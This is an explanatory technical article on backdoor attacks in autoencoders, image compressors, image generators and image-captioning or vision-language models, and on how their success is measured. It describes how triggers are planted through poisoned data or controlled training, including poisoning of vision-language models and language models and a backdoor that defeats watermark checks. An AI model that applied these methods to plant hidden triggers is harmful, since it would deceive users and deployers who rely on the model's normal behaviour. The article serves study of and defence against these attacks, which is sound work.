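# Backdoor attacks on image autoencoders and image-captioning models: how a trigger produces a chosen output, and how success is measured

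## Backdoors in models that produce images or text

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In these models, the trigger causes the classifier to choose a wrong category. Researchers have since put backdoors into models that produce images or text. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a backdoored one can return a different picture that the attacker chose in advance. A captioner writes a sentence describing an image, and a backdoored one can write the attacker's sentence instead, or insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise accurate description.

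### Two conditions

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary input and $y$ for the output that the model ought to give. Write $G(x,\tau)$ for the same input after the attacker has added the trigger $\tau$. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, define a backdoor by two equations:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(G(x,\tau)) = y^{*}$$

Here $x$ is a clean input, $G(x,\tau)$ is a triggered input, and $y^{*}$ is the attacker's target output. The first equation keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second ensures that triggered inputs produce the target output.

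The US standards agency, NIST (2025), credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Their paper, *BadNets*, trained networks to sort photographs of American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The training data also included copies of stop signs with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted on, labelled as speed-limit signs. The researchers tried three pictures as triggers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images their average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95%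 confidence.

The averages slightly understate the attack's effect on clean images. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately would notice. But no test on clean images can measure the second condition. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches some threshold. These examples carry no trigger, so a backdoored model passes as easily as a clean one.

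A network of ordinary design can perform its normal task and also respond to a trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a second, smaller network beside the first that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add this second network because the user has fixed the model's design, but training on the altered examples has much the same effect using the existing weights. In the traffic-sign networks, the researchers found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

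### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model nobody has tampered with gets them wrong. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to exploit the model. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern first and changes the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be as simple as a plain yellow square.

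An attacker can also make a captioner produce a chosen sentence without a backdoor. In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) printed a patch 30 centimetres square and had four volunteers wear it in front of a camera, where it filled about 5% of the picture. An unmodified captioner described the scene as "A bird is flying over a body of water". To make the patch, they adjusted its pixels step by step until each word of that sentence became the captioner's most probable choice. The full sentence came out in 73.1% of video frames, averaged over five video resolutions. The rate was 94.5% at 1080p and about 17% at 360p, where, they explain, the camera loses much of the patch's detail. A patch computed for one captioner also worked on others with the same kind of image encoder, though only 31.3% of the time on average when the aim was to replace the whole caption. A backdoor trigger, by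 contrast, can be nearly any pattern the attacker chooses, but it normally has no effect on models the attacker never touched.

NIST draws the line by what the attacker must control. Adversarial examples require control of the inputs at the time of use. Backdoors are, in its account, the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, since somebody has to plant the association and somebody has to present the trigger later. (An attacker who controls the training code or the model's weights can plant the association that way too.)

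Other attacks on training data need no trigger. In one type, which NIST calls availability poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model does badly on everything. An early attack of this type supplied a spam filter with spam messages full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to block legitimate mail. Such attacks usually show up in the standard accuracy figures, so they violate the first condition, which lets a backdoor go unnoticed.

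Poisoned data can also change how a model treats one subject without a trigger added to the input, a case that falls between wholesale damage and a backdoor. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies the Shadowcast attack as poisoning rather than a backdoor because this kind of poisoning acts on ordinary inputs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that combine vision and language, lists Shadowcast among backdoors. The survey's classification fits the two equations above better, because a backdoor needs some trigger $\tau$ that a clean input lacks.

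### How the models are built

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers, the code, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image:

$$\hat{x} = D(E(x))$$

Training adjusts both networks to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) gives the code sizes for some widely used autoencoders. The autoencoders in the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL cut height and width by a factor of eight and keep four numbers at each remaining position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a code of 16,384 numbers, a compression of 48 to 1. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX keep sixteen numbers per position, so their compression is 12 to 1.

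Autoencoders matter because modern image generators work on the compressed code and use the decoder to turn it into the visible picture, as *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) explains. Autoencoders are also used to detect fraud and other anomalies. One trained only on normal data reconstructs unusual items badly, and the large error flags them. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), who built the first backdoored autoencoder in *BAAAN*, name evading this detection as one of the dangers.

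A captioner has an encoder and a decoder as well, but its decoder writes words. The classic design comes from Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*. A convolutional network, the type then standard for recognising objects, condenses the image into a list of numbers, its features. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, receives those features once and then produces the caption one word at a time. It begins from a special start word, and at each step it gives a probability to every word in its dictionary, taking into account the image and the words so far. It stops when it produces a special stop word. The probability of a whole sentence $S$ for an image $I$ is the product of these steps, or in logarithms a sum:

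$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

Training raises this sum for captions that people have written. To make the model produce a particular sentence, an attacker must make every word likely given the image and the preceding words. But Zhang and colleagues point out that words such as "of" and "the" depend mostly on the preceding words and hardly on the image, so their patch concentrates on nouns, verbs and other words that carry content. A similar dependence on earlier words probably helps backdoors, because a model that has produced the first few words of a memorised sentence tends to produce the rest.

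Most recent work concerns vision-language models, which can caption images and answer questions about them. *BackdoorVLM* divides these models into three parts: an image encoder that extracts features, a connecting layer that converts the features into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model, which writes the answer from the converted features and the user's text prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL still has this layout, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its connecting layer is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into a single unit, which the language model processes like a word. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several depths of the image encoder directly into the language model.

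The trigger for an autoencoder or a classic captioner has to be in the image, because the model receives no other input. A vision-language model also receives a text prompt, so an attacker can use a phrase, a visual pattern or both as the trigger.

### Who could plant a backdoor

*BackdoorVLM* sorts attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. In a data-level attack, the attacker alters some of the training examples and somebody else trains the model in the normal way. In a training-level attack, the attacker runs the training and can change anything about it, including the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Both fit one expression. Training seeks the weights that minimise

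$$\mathcal{L}_c(\text{clean examples}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_b(\text{poisoned examples})$$

where the first term is the error on normal examples and the second the error in producing the target output on triggered ones. A data-level attacker has to accept the victim's loss function for both terms, with $\lambda = 1$, and can choose only what the poisoned examples contain and how many there are. Their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. A training-level attacker can design $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the purpose and give it whatever weight works best.

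Suppliers of scraped data are the obvious candidates for the data-level role, and they need not have compiled the dataset themselves. Large collections of captioned images are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains expire, and anyone may buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. They knew of no real attack on such a dataset at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined added integrity checks after being warned.

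This route is limited for captioners because the buyer of a domain can swap the picture but not its caption, which stays fixed in the published list. An attacker could look for domains whose existing captions suit the purpose. But putting the same unusual target sentence on thousands of images would almost certainly require someone who can also edit the captions, such as the dataset's compiler or a contractor who writes its captions.

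The poisoning rate can mislead as a measure of how many poisoned examples an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into text-only language models of any size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The target behaviour was simple, a disruption of the model's service, so the number may not apply to captioning. The result does suggest that a low poisoning rate alone doesn't make a huge dataset safe.

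A training-level attacker publishes the model's weights or trains the model on a customer's behalf. Tran and Nguyen assume such a malicious provider. They note that adapting a large vision-language model takes hundreds to thousands of hours of processor time, so many organisations start from a model that someone else has published. The provider does not know what data those organisations will use for further training, so it has to plant the backdoor with public data that resembles it. Further training by the customer may weaken the backdoor without removing it. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. The same trigger lowered the score of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

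The two positions leave the victim with different evidence. A victim who trains on poisoned data can search the whole dataset, as *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes for its defence, but does not know which examples are bad. Someone who downloads a finished model may never see the training data, but has the weights and perhaps, as *BadCLIP++* (2026) allows, some clean data of their own to test with.

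Papers disagree about whether poisoned data alone is enough to backdoor a generative model. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) states that all existing backdoors in generative models required control over training. This is too strong for models that write text, because *BackdoorVLM* lists ten attacks on vision-language models and classes six of them as data-level. The claim was closer to the truth for models that produce images, and the first autoencoder attack did assume control of training. It is now out of date, because *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a data-only attack on models that generate both images and text.

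### When the output is an image or a sentence

With a classifier, checking the second condition takes one comparison, since the label either is the target or is not. Images and sentences give the attacker more choice about what $y^{*}$ should be. It can be fixed, so that every triggered input yields the same picture or the same sentence. It can depend on the input: Salem and colleagues trained autoencoders to return the inverse of whatever image they received. Tran and Nguyen built a vision-language model that, given the trigger, answers a question of the attacker's in place of the user's. Asked for the closest object, such a model might name the second closest, which is wrong but fits the scene. The target can also be only a part of the output. If the model would normally write the words $s_1, \ldots, s_L$, the attacker may be content with

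$$s_1, \ldots, s_i,\; s_{\text{target}},\; s_{i+1}, \ldots, s_L$$

in which a chosen phrase turns up somewhere in an otherwise normal sentence. And in the models that *Token by Token, Compromised* studies, a single phrase in the prompt can bring out a chosen image and a chosen text together.

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. A decoder rarely reproduces a target image pixel for pixel, so they measure the distance between the output and the target, for instance as the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and choose how small it must be to count as a success. A caption may count as a success if it matches the target sentence exactly, if it merely contains the target phrase, or if it has the same meaning. A caption that contains the attacker's phrase amid gibberish would meet the second criterion but not the first.

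Whether a backdoored model still works normally on clean inputs is also a matter of degree. An autoencoder should reproduce its input, but even one without a backdoor returns a slightly degraded copy, and a photograph has many correct captions. Researchers therefore usually measure a backdoored model's utility, meaning how well it does its ordinary job on clean inputs, by comparing its performance with that of a similar model trained without the backdoor.

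## Training an autoencoder to return a chosen image

In *BAAAN* (October 2020), Salem and colleagues backdoor an autoencoder with a small change to its ordinary training. Ordinary training reduces a loss $\mathcal{L}(x, x')$, which measures the difference between each image $x$ and its rebuilt version $x'$. The attacker, who runs the training, uses this loss for some batches of images. In the others, the attacker adds the trigger to every image and compares the rebuilt image with the target image $x_t$ instead of the original, so the loss becomes $\mathcal{L}(x_t, x')$. Because both kinds of batch train the same weights, the network can keep both losses low only by copying images that lack the trigger and producing the target for images that have it.

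### The two targets

Salem and colleagues tried this on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels). The trigger was a square in one of the top corners, white on the digits and pink on the colour images. It was 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST, 7 by 7 on CIFAR-10 and 20 by 20 on CelebA, or between 2.4% and 4.8% of the image. For the two colour datasets, the loss was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For MNIST, it was binary cross-entropy, which treats each pixel's brightness as the probability that the pixel is white.

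The training data combined the whole original set with a triggered copy of it, so roughly half of the images carried the trigger. That is a far larger share than anyone could slip into somebody else's dataset, but an attacker who runs the training doesn't need to keep it small.

The experiments used two targets: a fixed picture and the inverse of the triggered image, like a photographic negative. Backdoor error was measured by adding the trigger to all the test images and calculating the mean squared error (MSE) between the outputs and the target. Utility was measured as the MSE between clean test images and their reconstructions.

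| Dataset | Backdoor error, fixed picture | Rise in clean error, fixed picture | Backdoor error, inverted image | Rise in clean error, inverted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | almost 0 | 0.000691 | 0.002736 | 0.000495 |
| CIFAR-10 | almost 0 | 0.000566 | 0.010677 | 0.000872 |
| CelebA | almost 0 | 0.000769 | 0.003605 | 0.000423 |

The rises in clean error, which Salem and colleagues call negligible, are small in absolute terms but larger in proportion to the original error. The CelebA autoencoder with the inverted target had an error of 0.0031 on clean images. Without the backdoor it would have been about 0.0027, so the backdoor raised the error by roughly 16%. The fixed picture raised it by about 29%. The difference isn't visible in the sample images, which look well reconstructed, and a customer would need a clean model of the same design to measure it. The paper gives a single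 figure for each case, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Chance might also explain why the fixed picture, which the network reproduced almost perfectly, raised clean error more than the inverted target on two of the three datasets.

### Why the fixed picture is easier

An invented example with a single pixel can explain the gap between the two backdoor errors. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, and let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Many neural networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A small network that computes

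$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) + t\,c$$

has a backdoor with the fixed target $c$. Without the trigger, the output is $x$. With it, $x - 1$ cannot be positive, so the first term vanishes and the output is $c$. A network that computes

$$x + t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + t - 1)$$

has a backdoor with the inverted target. Without the trigger, the ReLU term is zero and the output is again $x$. With the trigger, the output is $x + 1 - 2x$, which is $1 - x$.

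An autoencoder divides this work between an encoder and a decoder. For the fixed target, the encoder can send two numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$ and $t$. On a triggered input these are always 0 and 1, whatever the picture was. They are enough for the decoder to produce $c$, because $c$ is stored in the decoder's weights. For the inverted target, the encoder has to send $x$ as well as $t$.

The code of a real autoencoder is too small to hold every detail of an image, so the decoder receives something like $x + e$, where $e$ is an error. It outputs $x + e$ for a clean input and $1 - x - e$ for a triggered one. The targets are $x$ and the inverted image $1 - x$, so the squared error is $e^2$ in both cases.

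Returning a memorised picture is easier than copying a new one, so the backdoor error should be close to zero when the target is a fixed picture and close to the ordinary reconstruction error when it is an inverted copy of the input. The results on CelebA, the only dataset for which the paper states the clean error as a number, are consistent with this. The backdoor error for the inverted image was 0.0036, and the error on clean images was 0.0031. A near-zero backdoor error with a fixed picture is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could control outputs that depend on the input.

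### When the original leaks into the output

The one-pixel network discards the original image when the trigger appears, but a trained network may not learn to do so. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, studied autoencoders for point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points (2,048 in this study). In their training data, 10% of the shapes carried a trigger and shared one fixed target shape, such as a computer monitor or an earphone. They measured error by the Chamfer distance, which depends on how far each point of one shape lies from the nearest point of the other.

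The results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a small ball of extra points, the outputs were closer to the target than ordinary reconstructions were to their inputs, as expected from the one-pixel example. On one dataset, ShapeNetPart, the distances were 0.0016 and 0.0042. When the trigger deformed the object's whole surface, the outputs often kept the form of the original object, and their distance to the target on the same dataset was 0.0221, compared with 0.0059 for ordinary reconstruction. A stronger deformation moved the output away from the original and towards the target.

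Yang and colleagues explain this by writing the code of a triggered input as a sum:

$$z = z_{\text{target}} + a_{\text{source}} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the code that the decoder would turn into the target. The second is a remnant of the original object's category, and the third is noise. In the one-pixel example, the second term is zero. In their trained networks, the codes of triggered objects such as chairs and tables formed separate clusters by category, and the remnant shifted the output towards the original shape. Forcing every triggered code to match the target's code would remove the remnant, but they report that this can ruin the reconstruction of clean shapes.

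To address this, they use a less strict penalty that pushes the triggered codes into a single bell-shaped distribution without fixing its center. For the deformation trigger on ShapeNetPart, it reduced the distance to the target from 22.1 to 13.8, still more than twice the ordinary reconstruction error. In some cases, the penalty also increased the error on clean shapes. With the ball of points on another dataset, ModelNet10, that error rose from 5.4 to 6.2, while the distance to the target fell only from 1.5 to 1.3.

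Yang and colleagues criticise *BAAAN* for testing only simple patch triggers and for not exploring the mechanism. The near-zero errors reported in 2020 may not generalise to other triggers, because a bright square is easy to detect and half of the training images carried it. With a fainter trigger or fewer triggered examples, an image autoencoder might well return a mixture of the target and the original, though the point-cloud results cannot establish this for images.

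### The claim about anomaly detection

Salem and colleagues' experiments do not support their warning about evading anomaly detection, and the two targets they tested would make detection more likely.

Anomaly detectors built on autoencoders flag inputs with large reconstruction errors. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, flags the 5% of items with the largest errors. An anomaly goes undetected only if the autoencoder reproduces it closely.

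With a fixed target, the output is the attacker's picture, which normally looks nothing like the anomaly, so the reconstruction error is large. With the inverted target, the autoencoder returns $1 - x$ for a pixel of brightness $x$, so the squared error is $(2x - 1)^2$, which is 0 for a mid-grey pixel and 1 for a black or white one. If brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error would be one third, about a hundred times the error of the CelebA autoencoder on clean images. Either backdoor would make a triggered item stand out more, so an attacker could use it to cause false alarms by adding the trigger to harmless items, but not to hide a fraud.

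Hiding an anomaly would require a different target, a faithful copy of the anomaly with the trigger on it. The attacker would train the autoencoder to rebuild unusual items well when they carry the trigger and badly when they do not. Salem and colleagues did not test this. It is harder than returning a fixed picture because the details of the anomaly have to pass through a code that the network has otherwise adapted to normal data. It is easy if the attacker knows in advance exactly which item must get through, because that item can be the fixed picture.

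The general version is still plausible. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports that autoencoders without any backdoor sometimes reconstruct anomalies so well that they go undetected. In its experiments with handwritten digits, this varied with the random starting weights and with which digits counted as normal. Some codes can evidently represent unusual images, and an attacker who controls the training could try to exploit this.

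Other researchers have built backdoors to evade anomaly detectors that do not reconstruct their input. These detectors turn each item into a list of numbers and flag it if the list lies too far from the centre of the normal data, so the attacker only has to move triggered anomalies towards the centre. Cheng and Yuan (2024), in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, designed such an attack for sequences of computer log entries and remarked that research on backdoored anomaly detectors was still very limited. *BadSAD* (2024) applies the same idea to images. Both attacks assume that the attacker controls the training. They make the general danger more credible, but they do not show that a reconstruction-based detector would fail in the same way.

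### Image compression

Few researchers have returned to plain image autoencoders since 2020. Most of the later work concerns related networks, and the closest relatives are learned image compressors. These are autoencoders that round off the code and pack it into a file. Their training balances the size of the file against the error of the rebuilt image:

$$\text{file size} + \lambda \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

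Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* that poisoning the training data of an image compression model is difficult because each image is also its own target output. The same is true of ordinary autoencoders, so an attacker who adds pictures with pink squares to the training set only teaches the network to reproduce pink squares. To make the target differ from the input, the attacker needs control over the training procedure, as in *BAAAN*.

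Yu and colleagues used public images to retrain only the encoder of an already trained image compressor, leaving the decoder unchanged. This attack suits a setting where users have a trusted decoder but download the encoder from elsewhere. For each image, a second network added a different faint pattern, the trigger, to the image's frequency components, which are the same kind that JPEG uses.

One image compressor was given four backdoors, each with its own trigger, and the first two were tested on 24 photographs of 768 by 512 pixels. The compressor used 0.26 bits per pixel on clean photographs, or about 13 kilobytes per photograph. One trigger raised this to 9.05 bits, or about 445 kilobytes, while the picture still looked normal. Another kept the file small but wrecked the picture, lowering its PSNR, a measure of image quality in decibels, to 5.0 from 30.9 for clean photographs. The other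 two triggers left street scenes looking almost unchanged but misled a separate program that labels each part of the scene. The program labelled 78.2% of the targeted car pixels as road and 95.3% of the targeted vegetation pixels as buildings.

Yu and colleagues' triggers target file size, image quality and later processing, and none of them returns a chosen picture. In principle, an altered encoder could make an unaltered decoder return one by sending it the code for the attacker's picture whenever the trigger appears.

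Faint triggers are also easy to disrupt. In a compressor with only the quality backdoor, slightly blurring the triggered images before compression raised their PSNR from 3.5 to 20.8. This defense also lowered the PSNR of clean images from 31.0 to 28.8. Tripling the strength of the trigger largely restored the attack. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), by the same team, presents a new version of the attack, developed after they found that blurring, added noise and JPEG compression all weakened the original. The new version puts the trigger into frequencies that such processing affects less, and retrains the encoder on triggered images that have already been processed. The team also tested it on two more compressors.

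### Networks that turn one image into another

Networks that remove noise from photographs or enlarge them (super-resolution) train on pairs of separate images, with a low-quality version as the input and a high-quality version as the correct output. An attacker can alter one image in a pair without altering the other, which makes a data-level attack possible.

The first attack on image-to-image networks assumed a malicious provider who controls the training. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several denoising and super-resolution networks to return a picture of a bug whenever the input carried a trigger. They scored the results with SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two images are identical.

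A square patch in the corner, much like the one in *BAAAN*, worked well as a trigger but damaged the normal function of every denoising network tested. With ESRGAN, the output for triggered images matched the bug almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.997, but the score on clean inputs fell from 0.911 to 0.650, a drop any user would notice. A faint pattern over the whole image worked better. This trigger was partly an adversarial example, because it had first been adjusted to push the unmodified network's output towards the bug. With it, ESRGAN scored 0.993 on the target and 0.915 on clean inputs.

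There is no established explanation for the contrast with *BAAAN*, where a patch did little harm to clean images. The two papers used different tasks, networks and training data, any of which could be responsible. But the side effects are clearly not as mild as those in *BAAAN* for every network that outputs images.

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacked super-resolution models through their training data alone. It paired each triggered input with a slightly altered version of the correct output, which still looked like the original to a person but resembled the attacker's chosen picture in the internal features of a neural network. Using the chosen picture itself would have been easy to notice, because the same irrelevant picture would have appeared throughout the dataset. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 80.9% and 90.1% across five super-resolution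 networks and three test sets.

Guo and colleagues say that the outputs contain features of the target picture, but that they could not produce the complete image. For these figures, they counted an output as a success when a separate classifier recognised the target in it, and that classifier was right only 92.4% of the time. Measuring the MSE against the target, as *BAAAN* does, would probably have made the attack look much weaker. For one network, the success rate rose from 68.4% with 5% of the data poisoned to 85.7% with 10% and 91.0% with 20%.

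Compressing the poisoned inputs with JPEG reduced the success rate as the quality setting fell, sharply so for ESRGAN. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) similarly reports that strong compression can erase invisible triggers from poisoned training images before the victim trains on them. Many data-level results may therefore be optimistic, because researchers usually test them without compressing the images after adding the trigger.

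Several other papers from 2025 vary the position of the trigger or the number of targets. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked super-resolution networks that use a second picture as a guide to fine detail, and put the trigger in that picture. *MixBridge* (2025) describes three backdoors in a single network that enlarges faces or fills in missing parts of photographs. Each backdoor has a set of ten target images, and one backdoor replaces the input face with a different person's. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. The trigger was an invisible watermark of the kind existing software adds to images. When the input was watermarked, the model returned a preset target instead of the requested edit.

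### Image generators

*BAAAN* also contains an attack on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called the noise vector, into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. Since there is no input image to mark, Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the noise vector by setting its last number to −100, a value that practically never occurs in ordinary random noise. They trained the generator against two discriminators. One compared its pictures from clean noise with the normal training images, and the other compared its pictures from triggered noise with images of the attacker's choice. A generator of CIFAR-10 photographs learned to produce varied handwritten digits when triggered. By FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from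 real ones, its photographs were 1.6% worse than those of a clean generator and its digits 3.4% worse. When the target was a single picture, the error was again about zero. An attacker must be able to choose the noise vector to use the backdoor, and a company that runs the generator as a service could easily prevent that.

Newer generators contain an autoencoder, so they are a more direct successor to the 2020 experiments, but work on backdoors in this component is recent and sparse. In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) altered the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. Some checks for AI-generated images use this encoder to look for a hidden watermark. With the backdoor, the checks still detected the watermark in an average of 94.4% of watermarked images without the trigger, but missed it in 94.6% of those with the trigger. The attack cannot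 make the generator return a chosen image because it leaves the decoder, which produces the visible picture, unchanged. The closest counterpart to *BAAAN* would be an altered decoder that turns certain codes into the attacker's picture, which none of these attacks attempts.

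## Measuring reconstruction on clean and triggered images

Clean error and backdoor error can use any measure of the distance between two images, not only the MSE. Write $d$ for the chosen distance and $N$ for the number of test images. The two scores are

$$\text{clean error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d\big(f(x_i),\, x_i\big), \qquad \text{backdoor error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d\big(f(G(x_i,\tau)),\, y^{*}\big)$$

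Either score alone can mislead. A network that returned the attacker's picture for every input would have a backdoor error of zero but be useless as an autoencoder. Adding the two scores doesn't solve this, because a customer sees only the clean images, and a better match to the target can't compensate for worse denoising. Jiang and colleagues score both by similarity (1 means identical) and report the total, which hides the damage that patch triggers did to their denoising networks. One network had a total of 1.743, although its score on clean images had fallen from 0.894 to 0.744. The same design with another trigger and training method had a lower total, 1.733, even though it scored 0.817 on clean images.

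### Distances between two images

The simplest distance is the mean squared error (MSE). For two images with $n$ pixel values each,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

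Both measures ignore where the errors are and what they look like. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole photograph by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the same scores, as does replacing a black square that covers 1% of the picture with a white one. The three changes would look quite different to a viewer.

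SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure. The usual formula, which *3S-Attack* (2025) also uses, multiplies a comparison of brightness by a comparison of contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software normally applies the formula to small windows and averages the results. In a window with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the brightening gives an SSIM of about 0.98 and the grain about 0.67. The white square hardly lowers the average because most windows don't touch it, so SSIM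 is a poor guide when the attacker wants to change only a small part of the picture.

SSIM can fall below 0, although *BadRSSD* (2026), an attack on image generators, gives its range as 0 to 1. A photographic negative reverses light and dark, so its SSIM with the original is close to −1 wherever the average brightness is near the middle of the range.

LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, compares images through a network already trained to recognise objects. The network processes both images, and software records its features at several layers $l$. It then scales the features, takes the difference at each position, weights the channels and adds up the squares:

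$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(\hat{x})_{hw}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

$\phi_l$ is the scaled features, $w_l$ the channel weights, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ the height and width of the layer. A lower value means a closer match. According to *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), LPIPS reflects differences in texture and style better than SSIM does. But the value depends on the chosen network, and similarity in features can differ from similarity in appearance, which the *BadSR* attack exploited.

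Attack papers also use these measures to show how hard the trigger is to see. *3S-Attack* reports PSNR and SSIM, and Jiang and colleagues report LPIPS, comparing an image before and after the attacker adds the trigger. These scores do not measure the quality of the model's output.

### The CelebA figures in decibels

The backdoors in Salem and colleagues' CelebA autoencoders raised the clean error by about 16% when the target was the inverted image and 29% when it was the fixed picture. PSNR makes it easier to judge how large these increases are. The table assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the typical error is the square root of the MSE, converted to the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

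| CelebA autoencoder | Clean MSE | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.0027 | 25.7 dB | 13 levels |
| Inverted-image target | 0.0031 | 25.1 dB | 14 levels |
| Fixed-picture target | 0.0034 | 24.6 dB | 15 levels |

The inverted-image backdoor lowered PSNR by about 0.6 decibels, and the fixed-picture backdoor lowered it by about 1.1. If the pixels had run from −1 to 1, every PSNR in the table would be 6 decibels higher, but these differences would be the same. A change of one or two pixel levels out of 255 is hard to see, so "negligible" fairly describes what a user would notice.

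### Comparing sets of images

A generator that starts from random noise has no correct output to compare with. Researchers therefore compare a large set of its pictures with a large set of real ones, usually by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass every picture through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record the features near its last layer. For each set, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated pictures, the distance, as *DiffAttack* (2026) states it, is

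$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is large if the pictures differ on average, and the second is large if they vary in different ways. A lower FID is better.

FID does not measure whether each output matches its input. An autoencoder that shuffled the test set, returning a perfect photograph of the wrong person for each input, would have an FID of zero. For autoencoders and other networks that should preserve their input, FID can therefore only supplement a measure that compares each output with its input.

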